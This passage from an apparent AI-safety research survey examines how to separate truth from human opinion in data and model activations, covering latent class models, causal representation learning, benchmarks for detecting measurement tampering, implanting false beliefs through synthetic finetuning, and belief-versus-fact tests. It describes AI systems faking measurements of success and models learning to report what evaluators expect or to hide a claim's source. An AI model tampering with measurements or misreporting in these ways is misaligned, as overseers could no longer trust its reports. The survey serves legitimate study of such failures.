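Medical statisticians have studied how well analysts can detect such signs, because two tests for a disease may react to the same substance in the blood and so fail on the same patients. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to err together on patients who had the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of patient numbers, test accuracy and other settings, then fitted a model that wrongly assumed conditional independence. Three standard checks identified the dependent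 pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets and pointed to the other two tests, whose errors were independent, in 50% to 65%.

The fitted model also tended to overestimate how often the two dependent tests detected the disease, typically by about 9 percentage points. If many reports share an error that a few good measurements don't, the same mechanism could make the reports look reliable and the measurements faulty. The checks were better at showing that something was wrong somewhere, and did so in 65% to 74% of datasets.

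Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that adding the dependence to the model can give it more parameters than the data can determine, so that no unique estimate exists.

Another approach treats the shared error as a latent variable of its own. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for panels of 11 to 20 language models that judge texts. The judges may share a preference for long answers, for example, so the method tries to separate the quality of a text from such influences. On one dataset of preferences, Dawid and Skene's method picked the better answer 55% of the time, a majority vote 70%, and one version of CARE 78%.

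After separating the variables, an analyst still has to decide which one is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the one behind the strongest variation that the judges share, but they also suggest using a small set of examples that humans have rated. If there are many reports and few measurements, the strongest shared influence is likely to be H. Human ratings contain people's errors too. An analyst using this method can therefore remove a bias towards long answers and still mistake human opinion for truth.

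Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks what an analyst can do if the trusted reference scores share the judges' error. In this model each judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to all judges, and some noise. Each reference score is the sum of true quality, some multiple of the same common error, and noise. Let J be the covariance between two judges, A the covariance between two references, and C₁ and C₂ the covariances between the judges and each reference. Then

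variance of true quality = (J · A − C₁ · C₂) / (J + A − C₁ − C₂)

So two references can be enough even if both are contaminated. The formula fails if the common error affects a reference exactly as much as the judges, because the denominator is then zero. If a further error affects all judges and references equally, it is mistaken for quality. Sunkavalli recommends testing whether a panel fits the model before using the formula. Neither of the two real panels tested, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, fit the model, so the formula has so far worked only on simulated data.

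### What "better than chance" assumes

In all these calculations, the analyst needs an extra assumption to choose between a solution and its mirror image. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common forms: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers are right at least half the time on average, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. Okkaoglu and colleagues impose a similar condition on each medical test. Mathematically, the choice is a convention about which class to call "yes", and Gu remarks that the proofs would work equally well with the opposite choice. Whether this choice makes "yes" mean "true" depends on facts about the people and instruments involved.

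The assumption that reporters are better than chance also presupposes that H is the right variable. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes that latent class models assume that all the tests correspond to the same underlying disease state. With reports alone, "better than chance" can only mean that reporters state H more accurately than chance. Every reporter can therefore satisfy the assumption even when people are wrong about most of the claims.

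Even if people are right about most things, they may be wrong about most of the claims in a particular dataset. Suppose a dataset mixes popular misconceptions with some ordinary facts, and people are right about only 20% of the items. With the same two instruments as before, H would correlate at −0.54 and −0.48 with the measurements, which would still correlate at 0.72 with each other. An analyst who assumes that people are better than chance must conclude that both instruments are worse than chance, and will label most of the misconceptions true. An analyst who instead assumes that M1 is better than chance gets 2q − 1 = −0.6 and finds that people are right 20% of the time. With a reliable measurement, an analyst can therefore determine which answer is "true" without assuming that people are usually right.

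## Which kinds of data make hidden causes recoverable

In the last section, the analyst knew which observations were reports and which were measurements. Text and network activations don't come with these labels. Each observed number may depend on truth, opinion and much else through an unknown mixing function. Causal representation learning studies when an analyst can still recover the latent variables and the causal graph that connects them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes it as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. Most earlier work on causality started from variables already chosen by someone.

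To see what a causal link adds to the problem, return to the truth score t and the popularity score h, but now let truth influence popularity. Suppose h = t + e, where e is the popular error, the amount by which a claim's popularity exceeds its truth. Let t and e be independent and standard normal. The two observed mixtures from before can then be written in two ways:

x₁ = 3t + h = 4t + e

x₂ = t + 3h = 4t + 3e

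Even an analyst who knew t could not tell whether the other latent variable was popularity, which depends on truth, or popular error, which does not. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out that data from a single fixed distribution always leave this ambiguity, because independent noise terms can stand in for the causal variables.

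Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish such observational data from interventional data, for which someone has changed how a variable is determined. Open umbrellas are evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Likewise, persuading people that human cells have 48 chromosomes does not change the cells. Data whose distribution shifts for reasons the analyst does not know, such as texts from different decades or countries, fall between the two.

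The theorems in this section mostly assume that the latent variables are continuous, that the mixing function is the same in all the data, and that different latent values always give different observations. The last assumption fails for t if the data consist only of reports, because a popular truth and a popular falsehood then look alike. Where it holds, one can at best recover the latent variables up to their order and a smooth rescaling of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot remove those two ambiguities.

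### Labelled sources

Recording where each item came from can help make hidden causes recoverable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every observation comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a time, a class label or a source, and that the latent variables are independent of one another within each setting of that variable. For n latent variables, if the setting controls k parameters of each one's distribution, the theorem requires nk + 1 settings in which the distributions differ in sufficiently varied ways. Two latent variables need three settings if only their variances change, and five if their means change as well.

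The proof compares the same observation across settings. Suppose that t and h are independent and normal within each source, with mean zero, and that only their variances differ. The log-density of an observation x then has a part that depends on the latent variables' distribution and a part that depends on how the mixing function stretches space. The second part is the same in every source, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one source's log-density from another's. What remains, apart from a constant, is

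D(x) = α·t² + β·h²

where α and β depend on the variances in the two sources. Three sources give two such differences, which is enough to solve for t² and h². Any other pair of latent variables that fits the data must satisfy equations of the same form, so its squares are weighted sums of t² and h² plus constants. A further argument from the smoothness of the mixing function rules out real combinations and leaves only a change of order and scale.

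An exception arises when the latent variables are normal and only their means change between sources. The rotated scores u = (t + h)/√2 and v = (h − t)/√2 from the earlier example are then independent in every source, just as t and h are, so no number of sources can rule them out. If t instead has variance 4 and h has variance 1 in one source, the covariance of u and v there is −1.5, and the analyst can reject the rotated scores.

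Truth and popularity are rarely independent within a source, since people believe true claims more readily than false ones, but t and e may be independent. If popularity depends on t and e in the same way in every source, the method can recover t and e.

In simulations with five latent variables and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three comparable methods that ignored the segment labels failed. Another method was trained to predict which segment each sample came from. When one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, this method predicted very accurately without separating the latent variables.

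There are two reasons for caution about text. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, such as words, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest, but don't prove, that identifiability is achievable for such data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* also notes that the theorem doesn't specify how many samples practitioners need.

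### Two views of the same thing

An analyst without labels may have pairs of observations that share the values of some latent variables. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the latent variables into content, which is identical in both members of a pair, and style, which may change. Content may influence style, but not the reverse.

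Two articles about the same chromosome claim, one from 1950 and one from 1960, come close to such a pair. The claim's truth can count as content because it is the same in both, and opinion about the claim can count as style because it changed between them. The arrow from content to style matches the arrow from T to H.

The analyst trains an encoder, a function from observations to a short list of numbers, to give both members of a pair the same output. If the output depended on a style variable, a small change in that variable would change the output, so the two outputs would differ with positive probability. This argument requires that every style variable sometimes changes. An encoder that gives every observation the same output would also match on every pair, so the analyst must either use an invertible encoder or reward outputs that are spread out. The theorem then guarantees that the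 output is an invertible function of the content.

That function may mix the content variables with one another. Two articles about the same claim share its subject as well as its truth, so the encoder's output would contain both, but no single number in that output has to represent truth. The theorem does not recover the style variables. Which variables count as content depends on the pairs the analyst collects. Two paraphrases of one claim from the same year share both truth and popularity, so both are content and the theorem does not separate them.

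Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content and five style variables, then measured how much of the variation in each group the encoder's output could predict. For content, the share was between 98% and 100%. For style, it was 7% when all the variables were independent, but 80% when the content variables influenced style and the variables within each group were correlated. A representation that captures only content can therefore predict style well, because content is one of the causes of style. Similarly, being able to predict popularity from a supposed truth variable does not by itself show that the variable is contaminated.

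Producing the right pairs was harder with images. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes in which they controlled the object, its position, the lighting and the colours, and trained encoders on altered copies. With colour distortion alone, the score for predicting the object's type from the encoders' output was 0.42 out of 1. Adding small random crops raised it to 1.00, because the alterations then disturbed nearly everything except the object's type. They conclude that it can be difficult to alter an image in ways that leave one chosen factor unchanged. Someone who edits text to make a claim sound more or less popular may face a similar difficulty.

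### Interventions on one variable at a time

Researchers distinguish interventions by how completely they override a variable's usual causes. A do-intervention sets the variable to a constant. A perfect or hard intervention cuts the variable off from its causes but lets it vary at random. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes, without necessarily removing the dependence. If an experimenter could decide by coin flips which claims people come to believe, that would be a perfect intervention on opinion. Better science teaching would be a soft intervention, since it would make opinion depend more closely on truth.

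Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the case where both the causal relations and the mixing are linear. They prove that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the graph and the variables, and that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case.

The popular error e shows why. Suppose someone changes the selection of claims so that the variance of t falls from 1 to ¼, while people judge claims as before. The variances of x₁ and x₂ fall from 17 and 25 to 5 and 13, and their covariance falls from 19 to 7. A model with t and h and a model with t and e both give exactly these numbers, because the popular error and the way popularity depends on truth have not changed. Now suppose someone also assigns popularity at random. Then h is independent of t, so e = h − t depends on t,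 which it did not before. A perfect intervention can remove a link between two variables but not create one, so the analyst can reject e.

Squires and colleagues recover the graph by looking at how much each intervention changes the data. For normal variables, the log-density is a sum of squares multiplied by −½, plus a constant. If the random assignment gives h a variance of 4, the sums of squares are:

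ordinary data: t² + (h − t)²

intervention on truth: 4t² + (h − t)²

intervention on popularity: t² + h²/4

The intervention on truth changes the sum by 3t², a single square. The intervention on popularity changes it by h²/4 − (h − t)², which takes at least two squares to write. Linear mixing does not affect the number of squares, so the analyst can find it from the observed data. If the change is one square, the variable intervened on has no latent causes. If it is two, the variable has at least one latent cause.

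The causal graph can help an analyst tell the latent variables apart. An analyst who is sure that the two variables are truth and popular opinion, and that truth influences opinion, can conclude that the variable shown as the cause is truth, though not which end of its scale means "true". But the graph alone can't establish what the two variables are. Expert opinion also influences popular opinion, so that pair would produce a graph of the same shape.

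If the only intervention is on popularity, the analyst can still learn that an arrow leads into it, but preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the mixing remains undetermined. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable can be enough even with more latent than observed variables, provided the variables are not normally distributed.

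### Holding one variable still

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial and makes no assumption about how the latent variables depend on one another. Suppose there is one latent variable z and the mixing function has degree 2. If a recovered variable ẑ reproduces the data through another polynomial of degree 2, then ẑ and ẑ² both have degree at most 2 in z. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. With two latent variables, t and h, the same reasoning shows that each recovered variable has the form at + bh + c.

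A do-intervention then holds h at one value while t continues to vary, and the analyst requires one recovered variable to be constant in these data. That variable has the form at + bh + c, which can be constant while t varies only if a = 0, so it is h apart from a shift and a change of scale. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues need data with h held at many different values, and even then they recover h only approximately.

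The theorem also covers filtered data, such as only the images with a certain background colour. This matters for truth because filtering doesn't require changing anything in the world. The records that share one value of a concept lie on a flat slice of the space of latent variables, called an affine subspace. This is enough to identify the concept that is constant on the slice, though the other variables may stay mixed together. An analyst who wants only truth could therefore collect claims that are equally true but vary in popularity and every other respect, without having to recover popularity.

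The condition that everything else varies is essential. If the filtered claims are all popular truths, t and h are both constant, and so is every combination at + bh + c. The analyst then cannot use constancy to tell t from the other combinations. A collection of true claims from chemistry alone would have the same problem, because subject matter would be constant along with truth.

### General mixing functions

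*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) uses the slopes of the log-density when the mixing function is smooth but otherwise unrestricted, so that arguments based on polynomials or sums of squares don't apply. The score function of a distribution gives how steeply its log-density rises or falls in the direction of each variable. An intervention on a variable changes the slopes only for that variable and its direct causes. If two datasets come from different perfect interventions on the same variable, the slopes differ for that variable alone.

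For example, suppose that two experiments assign popularity at random, with variance 4 in one and 9 in the other. The log-densities then differ by −h²/8 + h²/18 plus a constant. This difference does not depend on t, so only the slope along h changes between the experiments. If the analyst used the rotated scores u and v, the slopes along both would change. The analyst can therefore search for the encoder that makes the fewest slopes differ across such pairs of datasets.

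Varici and colleagues prove that this works for any number of latent variables, given ordinary data and two different perfect interventions on each variable. The analyst doesn't need to know which datasets share a target. If the mixing is linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, whatever form the causal relations take. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) shows that one intervention per variable is also enough if the causal relations are restricted instead of the mixing.

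The 2023 paper by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that three datasets are enough to recover exactly two latent variables, even when nothing is linear. The datasets are ordinary data, data from a perfect intervention on one variable, and data from a perfect intervention on the other. The result assumes that the analyst knows the number of latent variables and that certain coincidences between the original and changed distributions do not occur. It does not cover text, which has many more hidden causes than truth and opinion. For more than two variables, the paper's theorem requires a pair of interventions on each.

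### Environments that differ in several ways at once

In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) object that clean interventions are rather unrealistic. If the latent variables are unknown, it is unclear how anyone could intervene on just one of them, and cutting a variable off from its causes may be impossible in practice. They ask what an analyst can learn if every causal relation may change between environments while the graph and the mixing function stay the same.

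For linear relations and linear mixing, they need at least as many environments as latent variables. The relations must vary enough between environments, and the noise terms must have different distributions, at most one of them normal. For truth and popularity, two populations might do, one better informed than the other:

h = 0.5t + e in the first population

h = 0.9t + e in the second

Under these conditions the analyst recovers the graph exactly, but not both variables. Let h′ = h + 5t. Then h′ = 5.5t + e in the first population and 5.9t + e in the second. Like h, h′ depends on t in each population, has the same independent noise, and fits the same graph. With a suitable change to the mixing function, it also produces the same observed data. So the variable the analyst takes for popularity may contain an unknown amount of truth. A perfect intervention on h would have distinguished the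 two, because it would remove the dependence of h on t, while h′ would still depend on t.

Only the recovered opinion variable can be contaminated. Jin and Syrgkanis show that a recovered variable can contain one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the variable directly influences. In the graph T → H, opinion influences no further latent variable, so the condition holds trivially and the recovered opinion variable can contain truth. Truth has no latent cause, so the recovered truth variable contains only truth, which is the more useful result for finding T.

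Small changes to the graph can reverse this. Suppose that the subject of a claim directly influences both how likely the claim is to be true and opinion about it. Because opinion is the only variable that truth influences, the rule then allows the recovered truth variable to contain subject. If instead opinion directly influences another latent variable, such as what schools teach, which truth affects only through opinion, then truth no longer directly influences everything that opinion influences. The analyst can therefore recover opinion without contamination by truth.

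This remaining uncertainty is called the surrounded-node ambiguity. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that it is unavoidable under their conditions, and that it remains even when each variable separately receives several soft interventions and the mixing function is general. They tested their algorithm on simulated linear models with 5, 8 and 10 latent variables. The algorithm found the correct graph for about 80% of the models, and the median error in the variables was below 1%, not counting the contamination that the theory allows. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) had already called it surprising that soft interventions can determine the graph without fully separating the variables.

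Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, weakened the assumptions further. They allow a general mixing function, and each environment may change several causal relations at once, softly or completely, and the analyst need not know which. But they assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and that these functions are not linear in every environment. They also assume that influences along different paths do not cancel out. The analyst again recovers the exact graph, and the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

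Their proof uses the curvature of the log-density to find the direction of the arrows. If h = f(t) plus normal noise with variance σ², the curvature in the direction of h is −1/σ² everywhere, while the curvature in the direction of t generally varies when f is not linear. A variable with constant curvature is therefore a candidate for the end of a causal chain. Once the analyst has found the variable at the end of a chain and its causes, they repeat the procedure with the remaining variables.

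This takes more environments, at least eight for T → H by the formula of Ng and colleagues. They compare their theorem with one from 2024 that uses less of the curvature information and would need six. For a pair of linked variables, however, the earlier theorem guarantees only that the link can be detected, and each recovered variable may still be a mixture of both. The two extra environments and the assumption about noise together make it possible to recover the truth variable without any mixture of H. Ng and colleagues checked their theorem on simulations with three latent variables and left real data to future work.

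### What has to stay the same

Varici and colleagues mention a unifying 2024 account by Yao and colleagues, which treats multi-view and interventional methods as ways of fitting a representation to known symmetries, or invariances, in the data. For example, the paired articles share their content, two perfect interventions on opinion leave the distribution of truth unchanged, and a filter holds one concept constant by design. In each case, the analyst finds a variable by requiring the recovered version to stay the same wherever the real one does.

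The data alone are not enough, because the analyst also has to know or assume what stayed the same between two datasets. If the analyst believes that two collections of text differ only in opinion, but they also differ in how many of their claims are true, the method will fit the wrong invariance. The table lists what each theorem assumes and what it leaves open.

| Work | Main assumptions | What the analyst recovers | What stays ambiguous |
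|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Latent variables independent within each labelled setting; nk + 1 sufficiently varied settings | Each latent variable | Order and rescaling; also rotation if the variables are normal and only their means change |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) | Pairs with identical content; every style variable sometimes changes | Content as a block | Any mixing within the block; style |
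| Squires and colleagues | Linear relations and mixing; ordinary data and one perfect intervention per latent variable | Graph and latent variables | Order, where the graph does not fix it; scale, apart from a convention |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial mixing; data in which one latent variable is constant and the others vary freely | The constant variable | Its shift and scale; mixing among the others |
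| von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) | Two latent variables, general mixing; ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each; no fine-tuned coincidences | Graph and latent variables | Rescaling; order if there is no arrow |
| Varici and colleagues | General mixing; ordinary data and two perfect interventions per latent variable | Graph and latent variables | Order and rescaling |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear relations and mixing, non-normal noise; at least as many varied environments as latent variables | Graph; latent variables in part | Contamination by certain direct causes: in T → H, opinion may contain truth |
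| Ng and colleagues | General mixing, nonlinear relations with normal noise; at least eight varied environments for T → H | Graph; latent variables in part | The same contamination, and rescaling |

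## Whether truth can vary while human opinion stays fixed

The theorems about recovering hidden causes need data in which the truth variable T and the human-answer variable H sometimes vary separately. Such data exist. Suppose everyone expects the favourite to win each of 100 football matches, and the favourite wins 70. Before the matches, H is "yes" for all 100 claims of the form "the favourite will win", while T is "yes" for 70 and "no" for 30. The final scores show which claims are true. The table lists this kind of case and four others.

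| Case | What changes | What stays fixed | Who supplies the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events nobody has heard of yet | Whether the event happened | Opinion, until the news arrives | Witnesses and records, afterwards |
| A tampered sensor | Whether the diamond is in the vault | What the screen shows, and so what people conclude | Someone who opens the vault or knows of the tampering |
| An old error, such as 48 chromosomes | Opinion | The number of chromosomes | Later scientists |
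| Sealed experimental results | Which treatment did better, from one trial to the next | Opinion, until someone breaks the seal | Whoever opens the records |
| A computer-checked proof of a doubted claim | Opinion, once people accept the proof | The mathematical truth | The proof checker, plus people who confirm that the formal statement matches the claim |

In the cases of old errors and proofs, H changes while T stays fixed. A variable that changed between 1950 and 1960 for the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes therefore cannot be T. But biologists changed their minds because Tjio and Levan had measured more accurately, so this was a soft intervention that brought opinion closer to truth. The label is also a present-day opinion, so a variable that represents what biologists say now would fit every corrected error as well as T does.

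Sealed results can be cleaner because an experimenter can set T at random. If a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes holds a ball, nobody's opinion can depend on where the ball is. The experimenter's note provides the label. This is a perfect intervention on T, but only for a trivial claim.

Even when T varies while H stays fixed, T can be recovered only if the data reflect that variation. For example, nobody could recover football results from pre-match predictions alone.

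A case may also separate T from one version of H but not from another. Few people know offhand whether 1,000,001 is prime, or whether 1,000,003 is, and most would give the same guess for both. The first is not prime, since it equals 101 × 9,901, but the second is. The pair therefore separates truth from casual opinion, but not from the opinion of people who check with a computer, since they would get both right.

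### When truth is fixed, unknown or missing

Nobody can intervene on a mathematical truth, so an analyst can only choose different claims, such as conjectures that mathematicians found equally plausible, some of which turned out true and some false. For example, Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power, but a computer search in 1966 found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Collecting both true and false conjectures lets T vary at a fixed level of belief, but the collection includes only settled conjectures, which may differ from unsettled ones in other ways.

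Past facts are equally fixed. Sometimes a new measurement becomes possible, as when someone dates an old bone. If no trace remains of a fact, such as what a particular Roman soldier ate one morning, a claim about it is still true or false, but no label or measurement exists. No data could then show whether a model's truth variable has the correct value for that claim.

Some claims vary freely in truth but are too hard for people to check, such as whether a huge program contains a subtle flaw. Developers can plant a flaw so that they know the answer, but they then have to assume a variable that is accurate for planted flaws is also accurate for natural ones.

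A value judgment may have no T. If "this painting is beautiful" only expresses an attitude, there is nothing besides H to recover. If custom alone makes it rude to put one's elbows on the table, then T and H are the same variable for that claim, and no dataset can separate them. If moral claims are true or false independently of opinion, T exists, but people disagree about which cases could serve as anchors. Stating a standard helps because T can then differ from H. For example, most people can be wrong about whether a payment breaks a particular contract.

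### Tampered measurements

A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so its test results look exactly like those of a correct function. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, for which they built four datasets of such cases. When all the measurements are positive, they call the case a real positive if the desired outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

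Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detection method may use the measurements from both parts but not the true labels in the untrusted part. The researchers keep those labels for scoring. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Because all the measurements are positive for real and fake positives alike, a method that only follows the measurements scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

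One of the datasets represents the guarded diamond scenario with short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements report the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and description. The computer labels each program by checking whether a diamond object is still in the list. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

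One detection method uses failed tampering. If the shine measurement is positive and the hardness measurement is negative, something has probably interfered. The method trains a probe to recognize such inconsistent cases, in the hope that it will also detect fully successful tampering. This worked best on a dataset of stories about an AI system with a profit target, but was far from perfect. Some simpler methods scored below 0.5 there, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the test-passing functions, none closed much of the gap to a classifier trained on the true labels.

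The method needs some tampering attempts to fail, because if they all succeeded, the measurements would never disagree and the probe would have no examples to learn from. The labels also vary in quality. In the stories, the language model GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the supposed truth, so a detector learns to distinguish one GPT-4 judgment from another.

These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried a related approach on the models with reliable and unreliable personas described earlier. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained detectors to flag cases that a model processes differently from its training cases. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

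### Implanted facts

Researchers can also change what the training documents say while the truth stays fixed. In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume a false claim, and researchers train another model on them. The researchers know the correct label because they chose the false claim.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a model with 70 billion parameters, one at a time, training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. The claims included events from before and after the end of the model's training data, subtle technical errors, and contradictions of basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They tested how deeply the model accepted a claim by giving it tasks that never mention the claim. For example,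 a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

Most of the implanted claims influenced such tasks. They also survived a debate with another model and a warning that the model had just been trained on something false. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference in a second model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

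The researchers then applied probes trained on true and false statements of general knowledge. For most of the claims, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. A system prompt that argued for the falsehood had the same effect, although the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A direction that separates truth from falsehood on general knowledge can therefore track what a text asserts, even when the assertion is false.

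This does not prove that the probes found H. Documents are a model's only source of information about events after its training data, so its honest estimate of T should also change when the documents do. Resistance to inverse-cube gravity is ambiguous too. The model has read far more texts that state the correct law, so it may be weighing evidence or following the majority. A better experiment would implant a claim that most documents assert but that tables of raw measurements contradict.

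Training a model on false facts also changes more than its beliefs about those facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow topic, including false facts, leaves recognizable traces in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues tried to control for this by implanting 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones in a smaller model and training a probe to separate true from false on all subjects but one. On the subject left out, the probe recognized most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Part of its success may have come from style, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that implanting a claim in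 a 3-billion-parameter model also shifted beliefs that should have stayed the same, though such beliefs were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Retraining a network for each claim is also a problem, because most of the theorems assume that the mixing function stays the same. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any text inside a special tag in its prompt as fact. A researcher can then swap a false fact for its true counterpart without changing the network. On claims absent from training, the original model acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers, compared with 86% for the model trained on 10,000 facts.

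They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the network's middle layers. In the original model, these words appeared more strongly when the tag held a false fact. In the trained model, a false fact produced about the same readout as a true one. But the trained model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models retrained on one fact at a time. Sutradhar and Roger then added training that rewarded answers that didn't mention the tag. They warn that this could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without changing what it believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that measurement is the core problem in this work, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

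### A user's belief and the facts

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks that tests whether language models keep belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one task, a person says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The truth of X varies while the stated belief stays fixed, so the right answer is always yes.

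In the published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, all 24 models did worse when X was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Here, information about the facts interferes with an answer about belief, which is the reverse of the human simulator's problem.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested 10 models on 500 true and 500 false statements, using 18 phrases in place of "I believe", and found that the models often answered a different question from the one asked. Average accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false statements after "I vaguely remember", 28 points lower after "I believe", and 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". When a model checked the fact in its written reasoning, it answered correctly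 for 25% of false statements, compared with 76% when it didn't. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%. So a low score on this task does not show that a model lacks separate representations of belief and fact.

A high score on KaBLE would not show that a language model has a truth variable. The task involves what the user believes, what people generally believe, and what is true. KaBLE's statements are clearly true or clearly false, so general opinion will nearly always match the truth. The benchmark separates the user's belief from the other two, but it does not separate general opinion from truth.

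### Measurement exclusivity

Researchers who find a readout in a model's activations that may represent truth need to know whether it responds only to T. In *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that a learned variable exclusively measures a hidden variable if that hidden variable is its only direct cause. To test this, they check whether the learned variable still depends on each hidden variable when the others are held fixed. Their score, T-MEX, counts the results that differ from what the intended causal graph predicts, so a lower score is better.

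For T and H, this takes two comparisons. The readout should differ between true and false claims that people believe equally, but not between believed and disbelieved claims that have the same truth value. The table shows how often three hypothetical readouts output "true" for 1,000 claims, of which people are right about 800.

| Claims | Truth readout | Opinion readout | Blend of both |
|---|---|---|---|
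| 400 true and believed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 true and disbelieved | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 false and believed | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 400 false and disbelieved | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| T-MEX score, with enough data | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The blend is 82% accurate but fails the comparison between believed and disbelieved claims. Without the 200 claims that people get wrong, all three readouts would look the same and neither comparison would be possible.

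In simulations, Yao and colleagues trained one representation to capture a single hidden variable, then contaminated a copy of it with two other hidden variables. The clean version explained 99.8% of the variation in the intended variable and the contaminated one explained 94%, so the contamination barely reduced predictive accuracy. The average T-MEX score was 0.12 for the clean version and 2 for the contaminated one. As in the earlier simulations with content and style, the clean version also explained much of the variation in the two unintended variables (75% and 80%).

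A readout that passed would depend on truth and show no detectable dependence on the kind of opinion tested, for claims like those in the sample. The test needs the values of T and H for every claim, so it can't cover claims that nobody can label. If the labels for T come from experts and the labels for H come from a public poll, a readout of expert opinion would pass. A readout that depends slightly on H might also pass if the sample contains too few popular errors for the statistical test to detect that dependence.

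Errors in the labels can mislead in the other direction. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the researchers record opinion through one report that matches H 90% of the time, and a readout represents H perfectly. Among claims with a "yes" report, the readout gives "yes" for 97% of the true ones but only 69% of the false ones, because the report is more likely to be mistaken when the claim is false. The readout therefore seems to respond to truth at a fixed level of opinion, although it represents only opinion. Combining several independent reports would estimate H better and reduce this false signal.

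## Why correct feedback does not guarantee an honest model

Researchers who know the right answers can test a readout on questions that most people get wrong. Developers could also train a model by rewarding its true answers. Friedl and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that such training may still produce a model that reports what its evaluator would say, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct.

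### The training setup

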